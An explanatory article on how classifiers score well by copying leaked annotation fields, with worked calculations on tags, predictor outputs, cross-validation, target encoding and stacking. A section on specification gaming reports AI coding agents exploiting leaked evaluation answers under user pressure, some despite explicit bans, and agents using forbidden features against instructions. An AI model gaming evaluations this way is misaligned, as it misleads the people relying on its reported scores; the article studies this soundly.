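# Classifiers that score well by reading annotation fields: database tags, predictor outputs and how to detect their use

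## What annotation fields are and why a classifier might rely on them

A classifier is a computer program that assigns items to classes. It might sort genetic variants into harmful and harmless, hospital patients into those likely to die and those likely to survive, or network connections into attacks and ordinary traffic. Developers usually build one from examples that experts have already sorted, often taken from a curated database. Such a database holds measurements of each item, along with conclusions that people and programs reached about it earlier. An *annotation field* is a column that records one of these conclusions. If annotation fields stay in the data, a classifier can score very well by repeating them. Its score then shows how well it agrees with past annotation, and it can't use the same method on items that nobody has annotated.

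A simple example comes from genetics. A missense variant is a one-letter change in DNA that replaces one amino acid in a protein with another. Geneticists call the variant pathogenic if it causes disease and benign if it does not, and laboratories and expert panels submit these classifications to ClinVar, a public database. The values in the table below are made up, but the columns are of the kinds that Muneeb and Ascher (2026) assembled for a real classifier in *AnnotateMissense*.

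| Variant | Conservation of the position (0 to 1) | Disease flag in the database | Score from an earlier predictor (0 to 1) | Curated label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97 | yes | 0.96 | pathogenic |
| B | 0.93 | no | 0.11 | benign |
| C | 0.41 | yes | 0.88 | pathogenic |
| D | 0.18 | no | 0.07 | benign |
| E | 0.95 | no | 0.52 | none yet |

Conservation measures how little the position has changed across species and doesn't depend on anyone's judgment about disease. It is a mediocre predictor of pathogenicity in these rows, where a rule that calls every variant scoring above 0.5 pathogenic gets A and D right and B and C wrong.

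The disease flag is a *database tag*, an annotation field that a database or its curators wrote. Keywords, codes and record identifiers are other examples. The flag matches the label for all four reviewed variants because a curator who judged a variant pathogenic also ticked the flag. The next column is a *predictor output*, a score or class from an earlier model that now serves as an input to a new one. If the developers of the earlier model trained it on the same ClinVar verdicts, its high score for variant A partly reflects A's own verdict, even though the score looks more like a measurement than the flag does. The *curated label* in the last column is the class that expert review assigned and that the new classifier has to reproduce. Two of the three input columns may already contain this label.

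Variant E is flagged "no" only because nobody has reviewed it, but it gets the same "no" as a variant that a curator examined and cleared. A classifier that relies on the flag calls E benign, even though E sits at a highly conserved position. Most variants, like E, have no usable label. Muneeb and Ascher had ClinVar labels for 132,714 of the 90,643,830 missense variants they scored, roughly one in 680. They removed ClinVar-derived fields that they did not intend as inputs. Their fullest set of inputs still included the scores of established predictors, and they acknowledged that some of those predictors may have been trained on ClinVar too.

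### How developers train and score a classifier

The input columns are called *features*, and the answer column is the *label*. A program that learns from labelled rows is a *supervised* classifier, and the rows it learns from form the *training set*. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) formalizes training as a search over a family of functions f_θ, one for each setting θ of the model's parameters. A scoring function s(f_θ, D_train) grades each function on the training data D_train, and the search returns one with a high score. The formula does not include what a column means or who filled it in.

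Developers test a classifier on rows it was not trained on, called a *held-out set* or test set. *Cross-validation* repeats the training and testing with different held-out rows until every row has been tested. Muneeb and Ascher split their labelled variants into five parts with the same proportion of pathogenic variants in each, trained on four parts, tested on the fifth, and rotated until each part had served as the test set. This catches a classifier that has only memorised its training rows, but not one that relies on a disease flag, because the held-out rows come from the same database and also have their flags filled in.

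Studies of this problem use six measures of success. The right-hand column of the next table shows how a useless rule, which predicts that every patient survives, scores on records in which 2% of patients die. That is the death rate in MIMIC-IV, a large set of hospital records that *LeakBench* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used to test automated modelling.

| Metric | What it measures | "Everyone survives" |
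|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all items that the classifier gets right | 98% |
| Sensitivity | Share of actual positives (here, deaths) that the classifier finds | 0% |
| Balanced accuracy | Average of sensitivity and specificity, where specificity is the share of actual negatives that the classifier gets right | 50% |
| AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) | Chance that a random positive gets a higher score than a random negative; guessing gives 0.5 | 0.5 |
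| AUPRC (area under the precision-recall curve) | Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, averaged over all levels of sensitivity; guessing gives the share of positives in the data | 0.02 |
| MCC (Matthews correlation coefficient) | Correlation between predicted and actual classes, from −1 to 1; guessing gives 0 | 0 |

The MCC comes from the counts of true positives (TP), true negatives (TN), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN):

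MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

For the "everyone survives" rule, this gives zero divided by zero, which by convention counts as 0. The MCC tends to be lower than accuracy. When Muneeb and Ascher tested their final model on variants from a newer ClinVar release, it had a sensitivity of 0.907 and a specificity of 0.856. Its accuracy and balanced accuracy were both 0.88, but its MCC was 0.76.

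Accuracy is the easiest of the six to misuse. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) gives its use on heavily unbalanced classes as an example of a wrong choice of metric. AUPRC can also mislead, because its baseline changes with the share of positives. Deaths make up 2.0% of MIMIC-IV but 0.52% of the Chinese hospital records that Bao and colleagues also used, so they compare AUPRC only within a dataset. They also found that removing improperly used columns consistently lowered AUPRC more than AUROC, so a ranking by AUROC can hide the problem.

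Switching metrics does not solve the problem, though. All six metrics compare predictions with curated labels, so a rule that copies the disease flag would score perfectly on variants A to D whichever one is used.

### Leakage, shortcuts and specification gaming

Data miners call this failure *leakage*. *Leakage in data mining* (Kaufman et al., 2012) defines it as the introduction of information about the target that "should not be legitimately available to mine from". Kapoor and Narayanan describe a study that predicted hypertension and included anti-hypertensive drugs among its features. A model would not have that information for a new patient, and if a doctor already knows that the patient takes the drugs, predicting hypertension is trivial. The disease flag has the same defect. Kapoor and Narayanan stress that which features are legitimate depends on the task, and that judging this requires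 domain knowledge. Kaufman and colleagues did, however, derive a general method from an explicit statement of the modelling goal.

*Shortcut* is the usual word for this in research on neural networks. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) sorts decision rules by how widely they work. Many rules fail even on the training data, and an overfitted rule works only there. A shortcut also works on test data from the same source but fails when conditions change, while the intended solution continues to work. In the paper's toy example, a network learned to tell stars from moons by position, because the stars in the training images were always at the top right or bottom left. In another example, a pneumonia classifier performed well on X-rays from familiar hospitals but surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital,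 for instance from a metal token on the scan, and relied heavily on that hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions. Geirhos and colleagues remark that a lookup table would do just as well if the only goal were to reproduce human labels on a dataset, and a disease flag comes close to being such a table.

In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) use this AI safety term for behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". They describe a robot arm that was meant to stack a red block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm flipped the block over instead. They also mention a student who copies a classmate's homework to get the right answers, which is close to what a variant classifier does when it reads the disease flag. They use "specification" broadly,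 to include the training environment as well as the reward. On that reading, the choice of columns is part of the specification, and leaving the disease flag in the table makes the specification faulty.

A classifier that copies the flag fits all of these definitions, but they describe different things. Leakage is a property of the data, and the flag leaks whether or not any model uses it. A shortcut is a kind of rule, while specification gaming is a mismatch between a score and its purpose. A cow detector that responds to grass uses a shortcut without leakage, because the grass is legitimately in the photograph when the detector makes its prediction. Specification gaming can also occur where there is no label to leak. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells the story of a boat-racing program that circled a lagoon hitting the same targets and outscored human players by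 about 20% without finishing the race.

Shah and colleagues use *specification gaming* only where the specification is flawed, and *goal misgeneralization* for a system that got correct feedback throughout training and then competently pursues the wrong goal in a new situation. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly separates incorrect specifications from underspecified ones. Copying the flag could look like a case of underspecification, because the labels of variants A to D are all correct, and the flag rule and the intended rule agree on every training row and differ only at E. But Shah and colleagues also require that the system still be capable of the intended task in the new setting, and a classifier that has learned only to read a flag probably is not. Under their definitions, it would be an ordinary failure to generalise. For tables of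 data, the broad usage of Krakovna and colleagues seems more natural, because somebody decided which columns to include.

### The dispute over the word "gaming"

The objection to the word "gaming" is that it suggests a player. A classifier fitted to a table is a mathematical function, so it has no aims and cannot cheat. Talk of gaming also draws attention away from the people who wrote a bad objective. Even researchers who use the term blame the objective. Krakovna and colleagues attribute the problem to misspecification of the task and say explicitly that the learning algorithm is not at fault. Dharna and colleagues discuss programs that were supposed to progress through the dungeon game NetHack but stayed on the early levels killing monsters for points. They write that these programs "did not know that this behavior was undesirable". The failure lay in using game score as a stand-in for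 progress.

*Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) traces the worry about human-like vocabulary back at least to the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who argued in 1985 that such terms can mislead once their connotations get out of control. Geirhos and colleagues borrow a rule from animal psychology and advise against crediting a model with a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain the result. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on scheming by AI systems, sets a demanding standard for deception: an agent must mislead another while privately keeping an accurate representation of the facts. A decision tree that splits on a disease flag does nothing like this.

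Researchers who keep the word "gaming" define it by outcome. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) say an action games the specification if it scores highly on the evaluation function but developers or users did not intend it. The system's own intent is irrelevant. Shah and colleagues define goals similarly, without requiring an internal representation of a goal or a "desire" to pursue it. This is close to what *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) calls an "as-if" description, which establishes nothing about real intentions. Bao and colleagues take the outcome view furthest by applying "reward hacking", a near-synonym, to a deterministic routine that adds features to a model according to how much they raise the validation score. The routine selects the leaking features, although it contains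 no language model and nobody would credit it with a motive.

For classifiers fitted to tables, the two sides agree on what happens and disagree about what readers will infer. The critics have a point, because even writers who define the term carefully can describe a model as if it had motives. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues explain one of their own tests by describing what "a model that cares about getting a high rating" will do. The outcome definition is still practical, because an auditor can look at the score and ask the developers what they wanted, without a theory of what goes on inside the model. Its weakness is the word "unintended". Krakovna and colleagues concede that they have no objective way to separate an unwelcome exploit from a welcome surprise, and a developer who left a disease flag in the table may never have thought about whether the classifier should use it.

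A system that receives instructions in words, such as an AI agent that builds models on its own, can also disobey them. Suppose such an agent has hospital records and a metric to maximise, and its task is to predict death at the moment of admission. If nobody has told it which columns are off limits and it uses length of stay, Bao and colleagues call that a misspecified objective. If the prompt restricts it to information available at admission and it uses length of stay anyway, it has breached an explicit instruction, which they regard as closest to specification gaming. Only the first problem can arise with a logistic regression, because it receives a table and a score but no instructions in words.

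The distinction affects the fix, because stating the missing rule can repair an incomplete objective but does nothing about a system that breaks rules. In *Chasing the Public Score*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a workspace containing the answers to a public evaluation file, and simulated users pressed the agents for a higher score. In one comparison, explicitly banning exploitation of the evaluation cut its rate from 100% to 8.3%. Most of the exploitation therefore seems to have depended on the rule being missing from the request. The rest broke an explicit instruction. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues likewise found that explicit prohibitions substantially reduce specification gaming but don't eliminate it.

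## Why training favours a field that contains the answer

Training gives the most weight to the columns that best separate the classes in the labelled rows. A column that curators filled in after deciding on the class usually separates the classes better than any measurement, so even a training program that works perfectly will rely on it. Whether this does harm depends on whether the column will hold the same information when someone classifies a new item.

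### Which features are legitimate

*Leakage in data mining*, by Shachar Kaufman, Saharon Rosset and Claudia Perlich, is built around this condition. It treats a feature as legitimate for a given target only if whoever makes the prediction can observe the feature at the *prediction time*, the moment when the classifier has to give its answer, and use it to infer the target. A hospital's discharge diagnosis can be a legitimate feature for predicting whether a patient will return within a year, but not for predicting, on the day of admission, whether the patient will survive.

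*When Can We Trust Early Warnings?* (2026), which concerns forecasts of students' results from their activity on a course website, puts the condition into a formula. Each record r about student i has a time stamp τ(r). The records available at a cutoff time t are

R_i(≤t) = { r in R_i : τ(r) ≤ t }

and a set of features x_i(t) is free of leakage if it is a fixed function φ of those records and nothing else:

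x_i(t) = φ(R_i(≤t))

The program also has to discard the later records before it adds anything up or joins any tables. If it first totals a student's clicks over the whole term and then keeps only the rows up to week four, the totals in those rows still include clicks from week five onwards.

The formula is only as reliable as the time stamps. *Temporal Leakage Distorts the TGB Node Affinity Leaderboard* (2026), an audit of a benchmark for predictions on changing networks, distinguishes a label's query time from its availability time. The query time is the moment for which the model has to predict, and the availability time is the earliest moment by which everything the label summarises has happened. A label in the benchmark carries the stamp t but summarises a window from t to t + k, so nobody could know it before t + k. If a model receives past labels as inputs, a program that selects them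 by their stamps will let in labels whose content lies in the future. A database tag can have the same defect if its record shows only the date the record was created, because a curator may have added the tag years later.

Corrections cause a similar problem. The discussion of *three subtle examples of data leakage*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses the example of Enron's revenue for 2000. Overwriting the original figure with the corrected one makes it look as if forecasters had the corrected figure in 2000. The advice there is to leave the incorrect figure in the historical entry and store the correction separately.

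Some fields have no date. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) describes a model that predicts deaths in intensive care from the first 48 hours of a stay. The researchers excluded the diagnosis codes in MIMIC-IV because the codes have no time stamps and hospitals typically assign them at discharge, so nobody can verify that a code existed at 48 hours. They did not try to prove that the codes leaked but excluded them because they could not rule it out, which seems the right policy for any annotation field of unknown date. In an audit, they also found that an earlier version of their model had received the total length of stay, and they replaced all the results of that version.

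### Separating learning from prediction

Kaufman, Rosset and Perlich turn the legitimacy test into a procedure they call *learn-predict separation*. Whoever collects the data first records what each observation may legitimately help to predict, which in practice often depends mainly on when the observation became available. The developer then builds the training examples under two rules. Each example's features may include only observations that are legitimate for that example's own target. The training examples as a whole may contain only information that is legitimate for the targets on which the developer will later evaluate the model.

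A disease flag in a variant's own row breaks the rule about features, while a copy of a test row in the training set, or a column average computed with the test labels included, breaks the rule about examples. Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, calls these feature-level and example-level pathways. His benchmark covers leaks between training and test rows, some of which raised the average AUROC by about two percentage points, but leaves out columns that stand in for the label. He advises developers to split the data first and then fit every data-dependent step on the training part alone. This is sound advice, but it doesn't remove the disease flag, which was in the row before the split.

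Perlich gave an example of the full procedure in an interview for Data Skeptic's *Predictive Models on Random Data*. Researchers at Amazon wanted to know which customers might buy jewellery. They counted everyone who had ever bought jewellery as a positive and used spending in all other categories as features. The model found that customers who had spent nothing elsewhere were extremely likely to be jewellery buyers. This was true only because Amazon's records contained only people who had bought something, so a customer with no other purchases must have bought jewellery.

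The fix is to pick a date, compute the features from purchases before it and take the label from purchases in the weeks after it. A person whose first purchase is a necklace then has no features on that date and drops out of the table. Perlich added that developers often can't do this, because they receive second-hand data in which somebody has already added up the dated purchases into one total per category. Medical summaries that list a patient's illnesses but not the order in which they occurred have the same problem.

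### A tag that decides every case

A calculation with invented figures shows how strongly training can favour a tag. Suppose a developer trains a classifier on equal numbers of positive and negative items, using two yes/no columns. One is a measured feature that is right for 75% of the items in each class. The other is a database tag present on 95% of the positives and 3% of the negatives. Suppose also that the two columns' errors are independent within each class.

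The evidence in an observation can be expressed as a log-likelihood ratio, the natural logarithm of how much more common the observation is among positives than among negatives:

LLR = ln( P(observation | positive) / P(observation | negative) )

A value above zero counts towards the positive class and a value below zero against it.

| Observation | Share of positives | Share of negatives | LLR |
|---|---|---|---|
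| Tag present | 95% | 3% | +3.46 |
| Tag absent | 5% | 97% | −2.97 |
| Measured feature high | 75% | 25% | +1.10 |
| Measured feature low | 25% | 75% | −1.10 |

When the classes are equally common, the best possible classifier adds the two ratios for an item and predicts "positive" if the sum is above zero. A logistic regression with enough data will learn the same rule.

| Tag | Measured feature | Sum | Probability of positive | Prediction |
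|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | High | +4.55 | 99% | Positive |
| Present | Low | +2.36 | 91% | Positive |
| Absent | High | −1.87 | 13% | Negative |
| Absent | Low | −4.06 | 2% | Negative |

The tag determines the prediction in all four cases, and the measured feature only changes the classifier's confidence. On held-out items from the same database, the classifier correctly labels 95% of positives and 97% of negatives, for an accuracy of 96%. Accuracy with the measured feature alone would be 75%, so a developer who compares the two will keep the tag.

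If the classifier then runs on one million items that no curator has looked at, 10% of which are positive, no row will contain the tag.

| | Classifier with the tag | Measured feature alone |
|---|---|---|
| Positives found, out of 100,000 | 0 | 75,000 |
| False alarms, out of 900,000 negatives | 0 | 225,000 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 75% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 75% |
| MCC | 0 | 0.33 |

The classifier finds none of the positives in the new data. In the curated data, a missing tag was good evidence that an item was negative, because curators had reviewed every row. In the new data, the tag is missing from every positive and every negative, so the log-likelihood ratio for a missing tag is ln(1/1), or zero, but the classifier still subtracts 2.97 from each item's score.

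Accuracy ranks the two classifiers in the wrong order, for the same reason that it overrates the "everyone survives" rule. Even a developer who tests on uncurated items could therefore choose the useless classifier. Balanced accuracy and the MCC rank the two correctly. The measured feature also performs poorly, since only a quarter of its 300,000 alarms are correct, but it does better than chance, as a random sample of the same size would contain just 30,000 positives.

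Among the untagged items, the classifier still gives those with a high measured feature a probability of 13% and the rest 2%, so it ranks them exactly as the measured feature does. Its AUROC falls from 0.98 on the curated items to 0.75, the same as for the measured feature alone. Because the classifier still separates the two groups, lowering the cutoff from 50% to 10% would recover all 75,000 positives.

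With some training methods, the tag can displace the measured feature. Once a decision tree has split on the tag, a further split on the measured feature changes no prediction, and pruning for accuracy will remove it. A column that fully defines the label can similarly nullify other features, even those that correlate highly with the label. *Validity problems in clinical machine learning by indirect data labeling* (2023) uses this effect as a test for such columns, because a merely powerful feature does not produce it.

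The result also depends on how accurate the measured features are. A single feature would have to be right more than 95% of the time in each class to outweigh a missing tag, but several weaker ones can do so together. With three independent features that are each right 75% of the time, three high values add up to +3.30, just enough to outweigh the −2.97 from the missing tag. The classifier would then find 42% of the untagged positives. A majority vote of the same three features without the tag would find 84%, twice as many.

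Some databases record "not reviewed" separately from "no", so a developer can leave the tag out of the sum for unreviewed items and rely on the measurements. The developer has to program this explicitly if curators have reviewed every row in the training set, because the classifier then has no "not reviewed" examples to learn from.

### An earlier predictor tested on its own training items

A predictor output can cause the same trouble when every row has a value. Take an old predictor that is right on 99% of the items its developers trained it on and 75% of new ones. If a share f of the test items came from its training set, its apparent accuracy is

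apparent accuracy = f × 99% + (1 − f) × 75%

This gives the true figure of 75% with no overlap, 87% with half of the items shared, and 0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 75% = 94.2% with 80% shared. Geneticists call this kind of fault circularity.

The inflated figure is more harmful when the old predictor's output becomes an input to a new classifier. Suppose the new classifier also has a measured feature that is right 85% of the time, the classes are balanced, and both inputs are equally reliable for positives and negatives and err independently. The measured feature then has a log-likelihood ratio of ±1.73. The old predictor's ratio should be ±1.10 on new items, but it appears to be right 94.2% of the time in the training data, which gives ±2.79. The new classifier therefore follows the old predictor whenever the two disagree, even though the measured feature is more reliable on new items.

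| | Held-out items from the database | New items |
|---|---|---|
| New classifier, with the old predictor's output | 94.2% | 75% |
| Measured feature alone | 85% | 85% |

The extra column appears to raise accuracy by nine points but actually lowers it by ten. Without the overlap, training would have given the old predictor its proper weight, and the new classifier would have relied on the measured feature and scored 85%. This fault is harder to notice than the tag because the old predictor still works on new items, though much less well than the test suggests. The column also doesn't show which scores belong to items the old predictor had already seen.

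### Why random cross-validation detects neither fault

*On Leakage in Machine Learning Pipelines* (Sasse, Nicolaisen-Sobesky and colleagues, 2023) describes held-out data as a stand-in for future data. This assumes that the underlying probability distribution stays the same. Cross-validation can't test that assumption, because a random split draws the training and test rows from the same distribution.

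In the example with the tag, a random split leaves the tag on about 95% of the positives and 3% of the negatives in every fold. With 10,000 labelled items and five folds, chance moves the accuracy in each fold by roughly 0.4 percentage points, so nearly all the results will lie between 95% and 97%. Sasse and colleagues call it standard practice to repeat cross-validation with different splits, which reduces the bias that any one split might introduce. Here the repetitions would give a more precise estimate of 96%, but that is the accuracy on items that curators have already reviewed, so close agreement between folds doesn't show that the classifier is reliable on items they haven't.

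The predictor output is a problem because the old predictor was trained before the developer split the data. The split controls only which rows the new classifier can learn from. However the developer shuffles the items, about 80% of those in each test fold were in the old predictor's training set. Nested cross-validation, which uses an inner loop to choose a model and an outer loop to assess it, has the same problem.

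Perlich told Data Skeptic that such faults are not overfitting in the technical sense, because a held-out set from the same data "has the exact same problem". She had come across one in a competition to detect breast cancer from medical images. Adding the patients' identification numbers, which were supposed to be random, improved the model's performance by about 30%. The numbers fell into four groups. About 30% of the patients in the lowest group had cancer, compared with 6% overall and none in the highest group.

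The organisers had pooled data from four locations, including a screening centre and a treatment centre, and the number showed where a patient came from. Held-out patients came from the same places, so the number was predictive for them too. Perlich suspected that even a model without it could recognise the location, because each scanner had its own grey levels. She did not regret including the number, because that was the only way she could prove that something was wrong with the data.

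*bioLeak* (2026), which presents a software package for finding leakage in biomedical models, likewise argues that a billing code that follows from the diagnosis can leak the outcome even when the resampling looks well designed. It adds that an evaluation is meaningful only if the split matches the model's intended task. In the two examples above, the test set would have to show the tag column as it was before any review and exclude every item used to train the old predictor.

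Deleting the tag doesn't completely fix the problem either. Kapoor and Narayanan list illegitimate features separately from test sets that are not drawn from the population of interest, and the example has both defects. Without the tag, the classifier scores 75% on the curated items, but curators may have started with the clearest cases, in which case the measured feature would do worse on the rest.

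### When an annotation field is legitimate

An annotation field such as a tag is a legitimate feature if it will exist at prediction time and mean the same as it did in training. If the million items arrive with tags that curators have assigned as reliably as in the training data, the unchanged classifier finds 95,000 of the 100,000 positives and raises 27,000 false alarms, which is far better than the measured feature does.

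Curators may also have reviewed only some of the incoming items. If they have reviewed a share c of each class, the classifier finds 0.95c of the positives and its balanced accuracy is (1 + 0.92c)/2. This exceeds the measured feature's 75% once c is above about 54%. The labelled share of Muneeb and Ascher's variants is far below that.

A feature must be available when the prediction is made, but that may not be enough. *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for research that uses machine learning, criticises a sepsis prediction tool from the US company Epic because it used antibiotics as a feature. A hospital may well have the prescription on file when the tool makes its prediction. But a doctor who prescribes antibiotics probably suspects an infection already, so a warning that depends on the prescription adds little to what the doctor knows. *REFORMS* adds that researchers are more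 likely to include such features by mistake when a dataset has many columns, because nobody can examine every column closely.

The same column can be a fault in one project and a good feature in another, depending on how the model will be used. Perlich said of the cancer data that if the model were going to serve only those four locations, the developers should perhaps have given it the location explicitly. Apicella, Isgrò and Prevete (2024), in *Don't Push the Button!*, make a similar argument about *transductive* learning, in which a model has to label a fixed set of items that the developers already have. If a database is closed and every item in it has a tag, a model that fills in the missing labels can legitimately use the tags. Apicella and colleagues object to a survey that found leakage in about 30% of 100,000 publicly available programs, because it looked only at the code, which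 doesn't show what task a program was meant for.

Columns that determine the label by definition are a special case. For example, doctors diagnose some illnesses by applying an agreed rule to a few physiological measurements. *Validity problems in clinical machine learning by indirect data labeling* argues that these measurements are not leaking features, because diagnosing an illness by its definition is legitimate. *False perfection in machine prediction* (2021) also calls the relation legitimate, but adds that using such features defeats the purpose of machine learning, which is to find patterns that carry over to new data. If the measurements are available when the model is used, a model that applies the rule will give correct answers, but so would the rule itself, so a high score doesn't show that the model has discovered anything about the illness.

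For a predictor output, the main condition is that the old predictor's developers trained it on separate data. Perlich described this as a requirement of *stacking*, in which a second model learns how much weight to give the outputs of several first-layer models. The second model needs data that were not used to train any of the others. In the example above, separate data would reduce the overlap to zero, and training would give the old predictor a weight of 1.10 instead of 2.79. Separate data are not enough if the old predictor's inputs include a disease flag, because its output then passes the flag on to the new classifier.

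Developers who are short of data often try to meet the condition with cross-validation. They score each item with a version of the first model that did not train on it, then train the second model on those scores. Perlich warned strongly against this for small datasets. In an extreme case, a dataset has 100 items, of which three are positive, and the features are pure noise. Each item is held out in turn, and the first model, which has nothing to learn from the features, predicts the share of positives among the other 99. If the held-out item is positive, two positives remain and the prediction is 2.0%. If it is negative, three remain and the prediction is 3.0%. The second model can then separate the classes perfectly by learning that a lower score means "positive".

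Perlich and her colleagues showed the effect in simulations with random data. The second model appeared to do extremely well on held-out items but did no better than chance on a new dataset. Perlich said the problem goes away with thousands of examples, because the share of positives is then nearly the same in every fold.

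## Experiments that add leakage on purpose

The previous section's calculations used invented figures. To measure the effect on actual data, a researcher can add a known leak to a clean dataset and compare the scores with and without it. Three studies from 2026 do this. If the rows, folds and model stay the same, the leak must have caused any gap larger than random noise. But the researchers added the leaks themselves, so the studies can't show how often leaks occur in practice.

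### Four classes of leakage in 2,047 datasets

In the largest of the three, Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, ran 29 experiments on up to 2,047 public datasets. Each dataset has two classes, and the median one has 1,901 rows and 18 features. The main models were logistic regression and random forests, which average many decision trees. Roth put each dataset through a clean and a leaky version of five-fold cross-validation, with the same folds and random seed, and measured the difference in AUROC:

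ΔAUC = AUC_leaky − AUC_clean

A standardised measure divides the average difference by its spread across datasets:

d_z = mean(ΔAUC) / standard deviation(ΔAUC)

A high d_z means the effect is consistent, but it can still be tiny. If a leak added 0.001 to the average score with a standard deviation of 0.001, d_z would be 1. Roth therefore reports both measures and treats differences below about 0.003 as possible noise, because clean runs with different random seeds vary by about that much.

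| Class | What goes wrong | ΔAUC | d_z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimation | Test rows help to set quantities such as a column's mean, without using labels | about 0 | about 0 |
| Selection | Test scores or test labels guide a choice, such as which model to report | +0.008 to +0.045 | 0.27 to 0.93 |
| Memorisation | The model trains on copies of rows | +0.001 to +0.073 | 0.29 to 1.38 |
| Boundary | A random split hides a change over time or between groups | +0.023 (time), +0.01 (groups) | not given |

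There is little evidence for the last class. The figure for time comes from 14 datasets, 57% of which showed an increase, and the figure for groups comes from one dataset.

Picking the best of ten model configurations by test score raised the AUROC by 0.040 on average, and it did so in 92% of datasets. Roth introduced this fault on purpose, so the 92% does not measure how many published studies have it.

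Roth also repeated some experiments on samples of different sizes. The table shows ΔAUC for four of the leaks.

| Rows | Scaling columns with all rows | Best model by test score | Best of 10 random seeds | Extra copies of the rarer class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | +0.005 | +0.115 | +0.137 | +0.247 |
| 500 | 0.000 | +0.049 | +0.060 | +0.109 |
| 2,000 | +0.001 | +0.053 | +0.059 | +0.069 |
| 10,000 | 0.000 | +0.039 | +0.005 | not tested |

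In small samples, scores vary more by chance, so the best of ten is more likely to be a lucky one. Copied rows also make up a larger share of the training data. The gain from picking the best model persists in large samples because some models really are better than others, and the clean run chose one at random. Roth estimates that about 90% of this gain is luck at around 2,000 rows but only 8% at 100,000. The sharp drop for random seeds happens between 2,000 and 5,000 rows, where Roth switches from a group of 239 datasets to one of 152, so the change of datasets may account for part of it.

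None of the 29 experiments adds an annotation field. Roth excludes from the study leaks that require knowledge of the subject. A companion paper, *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* (Roth, 2026), describes software that blocks invalid steps in an analysis, but acknowledges that the software cannot detect a feature that encodes the target under another name. A larger sample is unlikely to fix that kind of leak, since a database tag stays just as accurate as rows are added. Two of the experiments resemble this problem, though, because they turn labels or predictions into features.

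### Target encoding and sparse categories

Many models can't use categories such as gene names or postcodes until a developer turns them into numbers. *Target encoding* replaces each category with the average label of its members. If 30 of the 40 labelled variants in a gene are pathogenic, all 40 get the value 0.75. When the average includes test rows, each test row's own label helps determine its feature value.

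Roth tried this on 1,208 datasets with categorical columns. AUROC rose by 0.021 on average (d_z = 0.46) and increased in 80% of the datasets. Numbering the categories without using the labels changed logistic regression's score by only 0.0006, even though that step also used the test rows. The increase in AUROC therefore comes from the labels in the average.

Sharma added a made-up column to eight datasets, two of them artificial, by assigning their rows to random categories of about five rows each. Because the categories were unrelated to the outcome, a model could gain from them only through leakage. He tested logistic regression, a nearest-neighbour classifier and a random forest on five splits of each dataset. With averages computed from all rows, the AUROC was 2.42 percentage points higher than with the safe encoding (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 4.89), though the median gain was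 only 0.72 points. The three models gained similar amounts, but the datasets differed widely. The gain was 9.79 points on a survey about extramarital affairs and 0.01 on a set of wine measurements, where the score without leakage was already close to perfect.

Sharma then varied the size of the categories, using only logistic regression. In a category of c rows, a row's own label makes up 1/c of the average, ignoring any smoothing.

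| Rows per category | Weight of a row's own label | Rise in AUROC (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 5.87 |
| 5 | 20% | 2.87 |
| 10 | 10% | 1.24 |
| 20 | 5% | 0.84 |
| 50 | 2% | 0.61 |

With balanced classes and two rows per category, positives average 0.75 and negatives 0.25. With fifty rows per category, the averages are 0.51 and 0.49, which are much harder to tell apart. A column with thousands of rare categories is therefore a greater risk than one with a few common ones.

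*CatBoost* (2017), which introduced a library for models built from decision trees, warns that leaving each row's own label out of its category's average does not prevent leakage. Sharma's safe encoding uses this method for the training rows. Suppose a category has ten rows, five of them positive. A positive row gets 4/9, or 0.44, because its own label is left out, while a negative row gets 5/9, or 0.56. A classifier can learn that the lower value means "positive", but this rule fails on test rows, whose values are averaged over all the training rows in the category.

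Sharma's safe runs may have learned such a rule. If so, they scored lower than they should have, and some of the 2.42 points would come from this loss. A third set of runs without the invented column would have separated the two effects. *CatBoost* avoids the problem by putting the rows in random order and giving each one an average based only on the rows before it.

### Why stacking did not leak

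A stacked model uses predictor outputs from its first-layer models as features, and these leak if a first-layer model scores its own training rows. According to *A Leakage-Free Stacked Ensemble Method for Multiclass Classification* (2026), this inflates the covariance between the outputs and the labels in the training data. The covariance shrinks on test data, so the second model gives too much weight to the outputs.

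*Out-of-fold* predictions are meant to prevent this. *Regularized Meta-Learning for Improved Generalization* (2026) sets out the procedure:

1. Divide the training rows into folds.
2. Set one fold aside and train each first-layer model on the others.
3. Use these models to score the fold that was set aside, and store the scores as new columns.
4. Repeat for every fold, so that each row has scores only from models that never saw its label.

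*CORE-STACK+* (2026) expresses the aim as a condition on the new features x_meta,i of row i, which lies in fold F_ℓ(i) of the data D:

x_meta,i ⊥ y_i | D \ F_ℓ(i)

Given the data outside the row's fold, the new features are independent of the row's label y_i. *CORE-STACK+* adds that the developer must also refit later steps, such as the weights that combine the models, within each outer fold of the evaluation.

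Before running the experiment, Roth predicted that out-of-fold stacking would leak, with a d_z above 0.3. The result was −0.22, so stacking scored slightly lower than the clean procedure. Two of Roth's 13 predictions failed, including this one. Roth concludes that the out-of-fold design works and that stacking is safe.

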